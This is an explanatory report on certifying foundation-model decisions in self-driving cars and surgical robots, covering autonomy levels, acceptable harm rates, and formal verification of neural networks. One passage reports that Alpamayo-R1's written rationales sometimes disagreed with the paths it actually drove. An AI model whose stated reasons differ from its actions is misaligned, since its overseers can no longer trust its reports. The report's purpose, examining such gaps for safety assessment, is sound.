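# Certifying foundation-model decisions in surgical robots and autonomous vehicles: what modest assurance would require

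## What the models decide in cars and operating theatres, and what certifying them means

Autonomous vehicles and surgical robots move close to people, and for decades engineers wrote the rules for how they moved. Developers now use foundation models for some decisions in driving and experimental surgery. These are large neural networks, trained on broad collections of images, video and text and then adapted to a particular job. Nobody knows how to prove that a network this large always acts safely, so a regulator or hospital that wants grounds for trusting one has to settle for a weaker claim and ask what evidence would support it. Two decisions, one in driving and one in abdominal surgery, illustrate the difficulty.

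### A turn and a clip

In an unprotected turn, a car has to choose when to cross oncoming traffic on a green light, with no arrow to hold the other cars back. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a model that makes choices of this kind. The model receives recent camera frames (from two forward-facing cameras in the published experiments), a record of the car's own motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction. It outputs a short written rationale and then a path for roughly the next six seconds, given as 64 pairs of numbers at tenth-of-a-second intervals. Each pair is an acceleration and a curvature, which simple equations of motion convert into positions and headings.

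The path can contain ordinary driving errors, such as relying on a gap that is too short or failing to allow for a motorcycle behind a van. It may also start correctly and then stop. The NVIDIA researchers show a stop-sign case in which an early version of the model correctly wrote that the car should accelerate after stopping, but then produced a path that halted partway and never resumed. In an unprotected turn, the same fault would leave the car stopped across the oncoming lane.

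The surgical decision comes from keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The surgeon clips and then cuts the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the artery that feeds it. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, runs close by and can look like the cystic duct when the tissue is inflamed. A model controlling this step would receive the endoscope image, the positions of the robot's arms and an instruction in words. It would output small movements of the clip applier and a command to close the jaws. The clip may land on the wrong duct, or cross only part of the right one and let bile leak. A surgeon can remove a misplaced clip but cannot undo a cut. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, treat this irreversibility as the main difference from chatbots, because a filter can catch harmful text after the fact but nothing similar exists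 for a misapplied surgical tool.

### How a model turns pictures into motion

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a foundation model that takes in images and language and outputs motions or commands for a machine. According to Li and colleagues, modern models of this type share three parts. A visual encoder turns pixels into vectors, a language model combines those vectors with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movement. Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model already trained on web data. As a result, a car can respond sensibly to objects that rarely appear in driving logs, but it also inherits known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to maliciously worded prompts.

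The decoder in NVIDIA's design starts from random noise. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the training rule compactly. Take a recorded human action sequence *a* and a random vector *ε*, and mix them:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·a, for t between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the action a. On the road, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions until it has a path, which takes five short steps in the *Alpamayo-R1* experiments. Two runs on the same scene can therefore give different paths. Any claim about such a model has to cover the random draw as well as the scene, unless the developer fixes the draw.

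### Adviser, planner or controller

Developers can put a foundation model in three places, which differ in how much stands between a wrong output and a moving machine.

An adviser produces words, labels or hints, and a person or another program decides what to do with them. DriveGPT-4, one of the early systems that *ExploreVLA* (2026) reviews, narrated driving scenes and issued no controls. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a later arrangement a dual system: a vision-language model does the slow reasoning, and a specialised driving module handles fast action. According to *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), this module is typically a learned planner that refines noise into a path step by step, much as Alpamayo's decoder does.

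A planner outputs a path, and a conventional controller works out the steering and braking needed to follow it. Alpamayo-R1 is a planner. In NVIDIA's simulations, a standard model predictive controller tracked its paths.

In the third position, the model is an end-to-end controller that directly issues steering commands for a car, or joint torques or changes in tool position for a robot arm. Much of the driving literature, including Alpamayo-R1, uses "end-to-end" more loosely for any single network that turns sensor data into a path, even though a controller still has to convert that path into commands for the car. For certification, the useful test is whether the system produces an intermediate output, in units an engineer can check, before anything moves.

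### What is on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs the largest of these systems. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model with two encoders. The faster one combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects and vectors. The slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, it can supply a signal that prompts the car to take another route. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The full model is too big to run in the car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce its behaviour and runs that on board, with a separate validation layer to check each path.

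The vision-language part thus advises, and a different learned component does the planning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. The same post describes the validation layer as "AI-based", although the layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic law. The car's certifier will want to know how much of that layer is learned.

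Waymo uses this design to argue against its rivals. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems, which Axios attributes to Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, cannot meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. He may be right, but Waymo published no test figures with the claim, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stresses that Waymo, like these rivals, trains its model end to end. The two descriptions can both be true, because Waymo trains the whole network jointly but also extracts objects and road layout in explicit form at run time, so that a separate component has something to check.

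NVIDIA supplies models for other companies to build on. In January NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It said the Alpamayo models serve as teachers from which developers distil smaller networks, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". In June NVIDIA (2026) announced a 32-billion-parameter successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which also outputs coarse decisions, such as yield, stop or change lane, for a downstream planner.

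The evidence in the original paper is respectable for research but thin for anything more. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the version that writes out its reasoning left the drivable area in 11% of runs, against 17% for a version that outputs only a path. The 25% cut in close encounters reported in the abstract is a fall from 4% to 3%, with margins of two to three percentage points on each figure, so it could easily be noise. The other simulated road users followed recorded tracks and did not react to the car, which is a real limitation for an unprotected turn, where much of the skill lies in anticipating what the oncoming driver will do. NVIDIA's test vehicle also drove through city streets without human intervention, but the paper gives no mileage for this claim.

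Wayve, a British developer, began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026. Fewer than 20 cars were available at launch, each with a licensed operator on board, according to The Star's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). The law requires the operator because the cars run under private hire licences. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, notes that a permit route for driverless services exists but that the service did not use it.

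Of these three developers, only Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* puts Waymo's fleet at 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities. Motional, another robotaxi company, removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas vehicles in December 2026.

### What is in the operating theatre

Surgical robots are much less autonomous than self-driving cars. Surgeons control the soft-tissue robots on the market today. On the best known, Intuitive's da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the instruments copy the movements with the tremor filtered out. Some orthopaedic robots do cut bone along a plan that the surgeon approved beforehand, but this is easier to automate because bone shows clearly on a scan and a clamp can hold it still, whereas soft tissue such as the gallbladder deforms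 whenever an instrument touches it.

Model-driven autonomy on soft tissue is at the research stage. Advising surgeons is the easiest role for a model to fill. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026) reports a foundation model that recognises ten basic actions, trained on over 11,000 video clips from six surgical specialties. Its developers combined it with large vision-language models to write plans for gallbladder and kidney removal, and surgeons from several countries judged the plans clinically relevant. Relevance is a low bar for a text that a surgeon reads, and it is not evidence of how a model would perform when controlling an instrument. Researchers are still building benchmarks for models that do move instruments, such as *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026), which covers vision-language-action models in laparoscopic robots. Learned systems have got no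 further with the clip decision than gallbladders taken from dead pigs.

### Levels of autonomy

Both fields grade autonomy from 0 to 5. Driving uses the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Surgery has no equally settled standard, but many authors use the scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* in 2017.

| Level | Driving (SAE) | Surgery (Yang and colleagues) |
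|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the system may warn | The surgeon makes every movement, directly or by remote control |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | The robot guides or steadies the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | The system does both; the driver watches throughout | The robot performs a task that the surgeon specifies and starts |
| 3 | The system drives; the human takes over on request | The robot proposes strategies; the surgeon chooses or approves one |
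| 4 | The system drives and handles its own failures, within set conditions | The robot makes medical decisions; a doctor supervises |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could | The robot performs the whole operation alone |

The same automation level means different things for cars and surgical robots. A Level 4 car needs no one watching it, while a Level 4 surgical robot still has a doctor in charge. Marketing adds to the confusion. Electrek reported that Mercedes-Benz would launch its CLA with NVIDIA's driving software as a "Level 2+" system, a grade that SAE does not define and that leaves the driver responsible. A level describes how the developer has divided the work between human and machine, but does not measure how often the machine gets its share wrong.

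### The terms of a certificate

To regulators, certification is a formal finding by a competent body that stated evidence meets a stated requirement. Machine-learning researchers, including Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) in *When to Trust AI*, use the word for mathematical guarantees about a network's outputs, with no authority involved. A network with such a guarantee may have no standing with regulators, who may also approve products containing networks about which nobody has proved anything.

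The requirement needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the turn, it might be "do not enter the oncoming lane if a vehicle in that lane would arrive within a set number of seconds". An engineer can check this against positions and speeds. Checking it against camera pixels is much harder, because no formula picks out the images that contain an oncoming car. The surgical rule, "close the clip only on the cystic duct or the cystic artery", is harder still to check, because the main difficulty is telling the ducts apart.

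A specification applies within an operational design domain, the conditions the developer designed the system for. Motional's driverless cars keep to downtown Las Vegas, designated pick-up points on the Strip and certain shopping and entertainment areas. These limits are geographical, and a domain would normally also limit weather, light and speed. In surgery, the domain would name the procedure and the anatomy, and might exclude acutely inflamed gallbladders. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

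"Modest assurance" serves here as a working name for the kind of claim such an argument could realistically support. Under stated conditions, harm occurs no more often than a stated rate, at a stated confidence:

P(harm per use | conditions D) ≤ p, at confidence 1 − α.

D is the operational design domain or some part of it, and p is the acceptance target, the maximum tolerable rate of harm, which an authority sets before testing. With α at 0.05, a system whose true rate exceeds p would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The claim is about an average, so it does not guarantee safety on the next turn or for the next patient. The average also depends on the mix of cases. A car that meets the target across a city's junctions overall may miss it at the five worst, and its average will change if the service moves to a district with more junctions like those.

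### One decision, the model, the whole system

People who ask whether a driving model is certified may be asking about any of three things, and evidence for one often does not apply to the others.

Take a single decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a change to one pixel. To rule out such flips, a verifier picks an input x with its correct label y and tries to prove that every input x′ within a small distance ε of x receives the same label:

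for all x′ in B(x, ε): arg max f(x′) = y.

A successful proof holds for every image in that small ball, but it does not extend to the next junction, where x is different. A driving scene also has no single correct path, so the verifier would have to replace the label y with a set of acceptable paths, which somebody would have to specify.

A claim about the model covers its behaviour over the whole operational design domain, but only for one particular set of weights. This is awkward for an industry that retrains constantly. Waymo describes a cycle in which it flags poor driving, generates better alternatives, retrains and checks the result in simulation before release, and each cycle produces a new set of weights. Distillation also produces a new model, so evidence about Alpamayo 2 Super does not automatically hold for the compact network that a carmaker derives from it and runs in the car.

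Passengers and patients encounter the whole system, which includes the model, sensors, controller, brakes and maintenance. It usually also has a runtime monitor, which checks each proposed action, and a fallback, the simpler behaviour that takes over when the monitor rejects one. A system with a fallible model can be acceptably safe if the monitor catches enough of the errors, but even one with an excellent model can be unsafe if a camera has slipped out of alignment or the model's answer arrives late. Sometimes the system includes a person. Wayve's London cars currently have a licensed driver, so their record will be evidence about the model and driver together. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) finds it legally unclear which of the two is driving.

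Regulators mostly care about the whole system, but most mathematical results concern the model's decisions. Much of the work of assurance is connecting results about those decisions to claims about the system.

### Why tracing code to requirements does not carry over

Safety-critical industries already certify software. The main standards (DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62304 for medical devices) differ in detail, but all of them have engineers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and trace the code to tests. An assessor can then check why a given line of code is there. At the stricter grades, engineers also measure whether the tests exercised every branch of the program.

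None of Alpamayo 1's 10 billion parameters is there for a reason of that kind. Most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Li and colleagues write the objective as

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ],

which rewards the network π, with parameters θ, for giving high probability to the action a_t that the human demonstrator took, given what the machine had observed so far and the instruction l. The rule about oncoming cars appears nowhere in it. The rule is implicit in the demonstrations, to the extent that the demonstrators obeyed it and the data contain enough turns.

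Developers can add the rule explicitly during training. NVIDIA's researchers put a collision penalty into a later stage of Alpamayo-R1's training, as one term in a weighted sum with closeness to the human path and smoothness of ride. The rate of close encounters in their evaluation fell from 6.2% to 3.7%. Training of this kind adjusts the model's weights to make violations less frequent, whereas conventional code states a requirement as a condition that the program either enforces or does not.

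Code coverage is no more useful, because a neural network performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so a short drive executes practically all of its code but tests hardly any of its behaviour. Engineers also cannot confine a change to one function and retest only that function. When the researchers rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for writing better rationales, the rationales improved from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but the share of cases in which the car's path matched its rationale fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 0.85. In the remaining cases, about one in seven, the stated reason and the motion disagreed or the automatic check could not parse the reason, so an assessor cannot treat the written rationale as a substitute for readable code.

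Ordinary software standards still apply to the program that loads the weights, the controller that tracks the path and any hand-written part of the monitor. A developer can also trace a requirement to data, for instance by showing that the training set contains many clips in which the driver yields to oncoming traffic. This is useful evidence that the network had the opportunity to learn to yield, but only tests or proofs on the finished weights can establish that it did.

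## Setting the tolerable rate of harm

Deciding whether a system passes requires an acceptance target, the p in the formula for modest assurance, which test results cannot provide. Suppose a developer's tests establish, at 95% confidence, that a driving system kills at most two people per 100 million miles, nearly twice the current rate on American roads. A regulator might still accept that rate for a service that carries people who would otherwise drive drunk, but refuse it for one that replaces school buses.

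Choosing p is a value judgement. A stricter limit keeps some dangerous systems out of use but also delays some that would have saved lives, and the people it protects are often not the people harmed by the delay. Researchers can estimate how many deaths fall on each side, but those estimates can't determine how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable in exchange for a cheaper ride for a passenger. Somebody also has to decide which harms count (deaths only, or injuries as well) and whether to count them per mile, per hour or per operation.

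### Fixing the number before the test

Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, nor the main American risk framework, which is voluntary, sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They propose a two-stage procedure. First, before any testing, a competent authority publishes δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variations, such as glare or sensor noise, within which that limit must hold. The developer then samples the model's behaviour and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

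The tolerable rate of harm, δ, should be set before testing, because a developer who already has the results can usually find a threshold that they meet. Levy and Perl therefore rule out letting the developer choose δ or inferring it from the system's behaviour. They compare δ to a speed limit. Driving below the limit is not always safe, but society tolerates the remaining crashes in return for mobility, mostly without admitting it. Publishing δ would make the same trade-off explicit, and people who might be harmed could contest it.

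The choice of ε matters as much. It covers only variations around familiar inputs, so it is narrower than an operational design domain. If the authority lists glare and lens scratches but forgets reflections from wet tarmac, a car can be certified and still fail on a rainy night. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if ε is badly drawn, a system would be certified as complying with a flawed measure.

Their worked example is an automatic emergency brake that has to detect pedestrians. They take δ as 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, borrowed from aviation, and divide it among the conditions that might blind the camera:

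P_total ≈ Σ ω_i · P(failure | ε_i) ≤ δ,

where ω_i is the share of driving in which condition i occurs. They set the weight for sensor noise at 1, because it is always present, but give no figures for glare or scratches. Suppose that glare affects 5% of hours and a scratched lens 1%. If the authority gives half the budget to noise, 30% to glare and 20% to scratches, the permitted hourly rates while each condition lasts are 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁸. The brake may fail 40 times as often from a scratched lens as from noise, because few hours involve scratches. That is reasonable for the fleet, but less so for a pedestrian in front of a car with a scratched lens.

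Levy and Perl leave open how an authority should set δ. They call for public deliberation and say that no major jurisdiction has yet held it. They also argue that for tasks such as real-time collision avoidance there is no accident record to start from. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary driving and common surgeries, which both have long records of harm.

### Four kinds of target

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour was derived from an accident record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, attributing a tenth of accidents to aircraft systems gave a rate of four such accidents per 10 million flying hours. The safety objective was to improve on this, with fewer than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth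 of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for all the aircraft's systems together is 100 times larger. Aviation authorities do not test software against the 10⁻⁹ limit, but rely on the traced development process in DO-178C.

The British government's draft safety principles, published in June 2026 and summarised by the National Law Review (2026), would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but this standard contains no number. It works well for judging a single manoeuvre, since an experienced examiner can say whether a careful driver would have taken a particular gap in traffic, but less well as a statistical threshold, because official crash statistics do not sort drivers by competence. The new United Nations approval rules appear to set a similar standard, "at least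 as safe as a human" (translated from German), judging by the headline of Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*.

The British draft has another objective, that roads should be safer with automated vehicles than without them. This target of lower average risk can be expressed as a number once today's rate is known. It also covers effects that a comparison between drivers leaves out. If cheap robotaxis increase traffic, total deaths could rise even though each car drives better than the person it replaced.

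Medical device regulators generally weigh a device's probable benefits against its probable harms for a stated group of patients, rather than fixing one tolerable injury rate for all devices. They can approve a dangerous device if the disease it treats is worse. This flexibility can leave a specific harm without a limit. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) examined gallbladder removals in 737,908 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. In the study's test sample, bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair followed 0.72% of robot-assisted operations and 0.23% of ordinary keyhole ones. Rates of readmission and most other complications were similar. Use of the robot for this operation had grown 37-fold in the previous decade. Setting a numerical limit on duct injuries would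 have required someone to decide whether 0.72% was acceptable.

### Whom an average can leave worse off

An average target permits some people's risk to rise as long as other people's falls by enough. For example, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives estimates for early 2026 of 1.60 deaths per 100 million miles in Mississippi and 0.47 in Minnesota, compared with 0.99 nationally. A fleet that matched the national rate would save lives in Mississippi but kill about twice as many people per mile in Minnesota as the drivers it replaced.

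Total deaths can also fall while deaths rise among one group of road users. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, but cyclist deaths rose by 4% to 1,148, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Le nombre de décès sur les routes américaines a baissé* (2026). Automated cars that protected their occupants well but misjudged bicycles could produce the same pattern and still meet a target for average harm.

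In surgery, the rate of harm varies with the patient. Mullens and colleagues found duct injuries in 0.15% of low-risk patients after keyhole surgery and in 0.33% of high-risk ones. An autonomous robot that injured 0.23% of patients in each group would match the overall keyhole average but raise low-risk patients' chance of injury by about half.

The British draft is meant to prevent this by ruling out any disproportionate increase in risk to a group of road users, but it does not define "disproportionate". A numerical version would set a separate limit for each group, P(harm | group g) ≤ p_g. This would require more testing, because a small group suffers few deaths and confirming a low rate takes a lot of exposure.

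### A budget for driving

The latest American figure is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, for the first half of 2026, according to Boursorama. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour,

1.02 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour,

or one death in about 3.3 million hours. If the car makes ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, and the allowance per decision is about 8.5 × 10⁻¹². The full-year rate for 2024, which was 1.19, gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and 9.9 × 10⁻¹² per decision. Either way the answer is close to 10⁻¹¹, or one death in 100 billion decisions.

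The starting figure depends on which deaths are counted. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12. The council counts more broadly than NHTSA, which includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The 10% difference doesn't change the order of magnitude, but it would matter a great deal in assessing a car that was 5% safer than the average driver.

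It is tempting to conclude that a driving model may be wrong only once in 100 billion outputs. That would be a far stricter demand than the one society makes of drivers, because most wrong decisions hurt nobody. The death rate is a product of three factors:

deaths per hour = decisions per hour × P(wrong) × P(death | wrong).

A wrong driving decision may not cause a death. At 30 miles an hour a car moves about 1.3 metres in the tenth of a second before the model decides again, and the lane it drifts towards is often empty. Other drivers brake, a runtime monitor may reject the path, and most collisions at city speeds are not fatal. If one wrong decision in 100,000 led to a death, the model could make a wrong decision about every 33 hours and still match the human rate. If one in 1,000 did, it could make a wrong decision about every 3,300 hours. Both proportions are invented, and the true one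 would depend on the road, the speed and the fallback.

Errors in successive decisions are correlated. A model that fails to recognise a motorcycle in one frame will probably miss it in the next twenty too, and those misses amount to one mistake. For an unprotected turn, it makes more sense to set the tolerable rate of harm per turn than per frame.

The same conversion reveals a problem with the emergency brake example. Levy and Perl set the target per hour but compare it directly with their test's estimate of the probability that the network misreads a perturbed image. At ten images a second, a brake that only just passed would misread an image about once in 28,000 hours, which is 36,000 times the rate they set out to certify. On the other hand, even as a limit on deaths, 10⁻⁹ per hour would be about 300 times stricter than human drivers' present record. An authority that copies a number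 from aviation therefore has to specify which event it is counting and whether the rate is per image, per hour or per some other unit.

### A budget for the gallbladder

The human rate of harm is harder to establish in surgery because researchers define bile duct injury differently. The meta-analysis *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists rates from 0.09% to 3.28%. The lowest rate counts only injuries that needed reconstruction, among 572,223 British patients. The highest comes from 183 New Zealanders who had already needed a procedure to clear stones from the duct. The large studies cited in *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) found rates between 0.08% and 0.3%. Surgeons have also improved. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification"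 system* reports an analysis of 307,788 cases in which the rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

If the tolerable rate is 0.3% and the robot's task has 17 steps, splitting the rate evenly allows 0.3% / 17 ≈ 0.018% per step, or one injury in about 5,700 attempts at a given step. This keeps the risk for the whole task within 0.3%, because the chance of an injury somewhere in the task cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step. The per-step limit depends heavily on the human rate that the authority starts from. In the table, the rates for major injury come from the review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, and the others from Mullens and colleagues.

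| Human benchmark | Injury rate | Even share per step (17 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Major injury, planned keyhole surgery | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Injury needing repair, keyhole, older US patients | 0.23% | 0.014% |
| Major injury, emergency keyhole surgery | 0.3% | 0.018% |
| Injury needing repair, robot-assisted, older US patients | 0.72% | 0.042% |

An even split is easy to calculate but clinically odd, because picking up a clip can hardly injure the bile duct, whereas cutting the wrong duct almost certainly will. If only three of the 17 steps could cause the injury, each could have an allowance of 0.1%. The steps are also linked. A model that mistakes the bile duct for the cystic duct when it places the first clip will probably place the next clip and make the cut on the same wrong duct, so adding up the risks of each step counts one error several times. But if the 17 steps cover only clipping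 and cutting, the dissection that exposes the ducts also needs a share of the 0.3%, which leaves less for those steps.

As in driving, some surgical errors do no harm, such as a misplaced clip that the surgeon removes in time. But for the irreversible cut, a limit on wrong decisions is close to a limit on injuries.

At least one surgeon has started by choosing a tolerable rate of harm. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes an analysis in which Sedlack supposed that the profession accepts one major injury in 1,500 operations, and converted this to 95 defects per million opportunities. The conversion implies about seven opportunities for error in each operation. One in 1,500 is 0.067%, which is lower than every rate in the table.

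### Which driver, and which surgeon?

"As safe as a human" does not specify which human, and the American average includes drunk drivers. Alcohol-impaired drivers were involved in 30% of US road deaths in 2024, according to National Safety Council data in Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). Excluding those deaths lowers the 2024 rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, a rough figure because the miles that impaired drivers covered should be excluded too. Speeding was a factor in 29% of deaths, but a similar subtraction would mean little because so many sober people speed. A sober person who switches to a robotaxi that only matches the average probably takes on more risk. Under the British draft, developers are instead asked to compare their vehicles with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in comparable places, which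 avoids this problem.

There are other reasons to ask for more than parity. Pedestrians did not agree to share the street with an experimental driver. Unlike one person's bad habit, a fault in a model's weights is present in every car that runs the model, and an update can make a whole fleet less safe overnight. The human baseline also changes. NHTSA recorded 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and projects 1.10 for 2025, so a car that matched human drivers in 2021 and never improved would now have a death rate about a quarter higher than theirs. Aviation set a precedent by making its objective for aircraft systems four times better than the existing record.

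The main argument for a looser standard is that delay also leads to deaths. About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If automated cars improve by driving in public, holding them back until they are far better than people could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Cars 10% safer than average would save some 3,700 lives a year if they did all the driving in the country, but a fleet covering a billion miles a year would save about one. While fleets are small, a strict target therefore leads directly to few extra deaths, and the case for relaxing it depends on a forecast that public driving will bring improvements that simulation and supervised driving would not. The effect also depends on who uses the cars. A service that mostly replaced drunk drivers late at night could save lives even if it were less safe than average.

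In surgery, the choice of benchmark could determine whether a robot passes. An autonomous robot with a duct injury rate of 0.6% would injure ducts less often than surgeons who operate with robotic assistance, but more than twice as often as surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments. Mullens and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be due to surgeons still learning to use the robot, which would make the robot-assisted rate a poor standard for certification. For patients who could have ordinary keyhole surgery, the benchmark should be the injury rate among patients of similar risk who had it, because that is the option they would be giving up.

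A hospital could not realistically use its best surgeon as the benchmark, because each surgeon causes too few major duct injuries for the hospital to tell an excellent surgeon from a lucky one. Between a third and a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused such an injury, according to figures in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, and those who have typically report one or two. A looser standard is easier to justify where no experienced surgeon is available, since the patient may otherwise face a long transfer or an operation by a trainee. Even then, the emergency rate of 0.3% is not automatically the right target for the robot. It exceeds the planned rate partly because emergency gallbladders are more often inflamed, which would make the task harder for a model too.

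## Proving properties of the network itself

If an engineer could prove that a model never makes an unsafe choice over some set of inputs, nobody would need to estimate its failure rate there, because the rate would be zero. Formal verification is the attempt to find proofs of this kind. The engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and tries to show that the network f maps everything in X into Y:

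for all x in X: f(x) is in Y.

In the red traffic light check, for example, X is a small ball around a single image and Y contains the outputs that rank "red" highest. X can also be much larger, such as every combination of gap and closing speed at which a car should brake.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return "proved", "violated" or "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "proved", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. A certifier can accept "unknown", which only leaves a question open, but an unsound verifier could lead the certifier to approve a dangerous network.

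### A network small enough to check by hand

Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the methods on a network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and suppose that y₁ must never exceed 7. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value at each layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so z₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does z₂. Then y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂ can be at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This bound doesn't rule out a value above 7, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

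In fact y₁ never exceeds 6. The first neuron reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, which makes z₂ zero. The second reaches 2 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, which makes z₁ zero. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it adds two maximums that cannot occur together.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ (first layer) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
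| z₃ (second layer) | 0 to 8 | 0 to 6 | 2 |
| y₂ (output) | −20 to 0 | −16 to 0 | 4 |

Each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, multiplies them by its weights, and includes more combinations of values that cannot occur together. After enough layers, the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything useful.

Tighter methods enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input h can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

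αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is h/2 + 1. Substituting it for both first-layer neurons gives z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7, just enough to prove the property. This bound is tighter because it remains a formula in x₁ and x₂ and so keeps some of the link between the two neurons. A neuron whose input cannot change sign within X needs no approximation, so small input sets are much easier to verify than large ones.

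### Exact methods and their cost

To prove that y₁ never exceeds 6, the verifier needs an exact method. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once the states of z₁ and z₂ are fixed, z₁ + 3z₂ is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. With both neurons on, it equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, which has a maximum of 6. The maximums in the other three cases are 6, 2 and 0, so the true maximum is 6.

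A satisfiability solver searches through such cases for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It assumes a state for one neuron at a time and checks whether any input fits all the assumptions so far. If none does, it backtracks. Many solvers also record the failed combination so they don't try it again. If the solver rules out every case, it has proved the property.

Branch and bound starts with bounds that take little computation and splits the problem only where they are too loose. Splitting the example at x₂ = 0 gives interval bounds on y₁ of 5 for one half and 7 for the other, so even interval arithmetic proves the limit of 7 after one split.

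The difficulty is the number of cases. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can usually rule out nearly all of these in large groups, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied a satisfiability solver to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft (the distance between them, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

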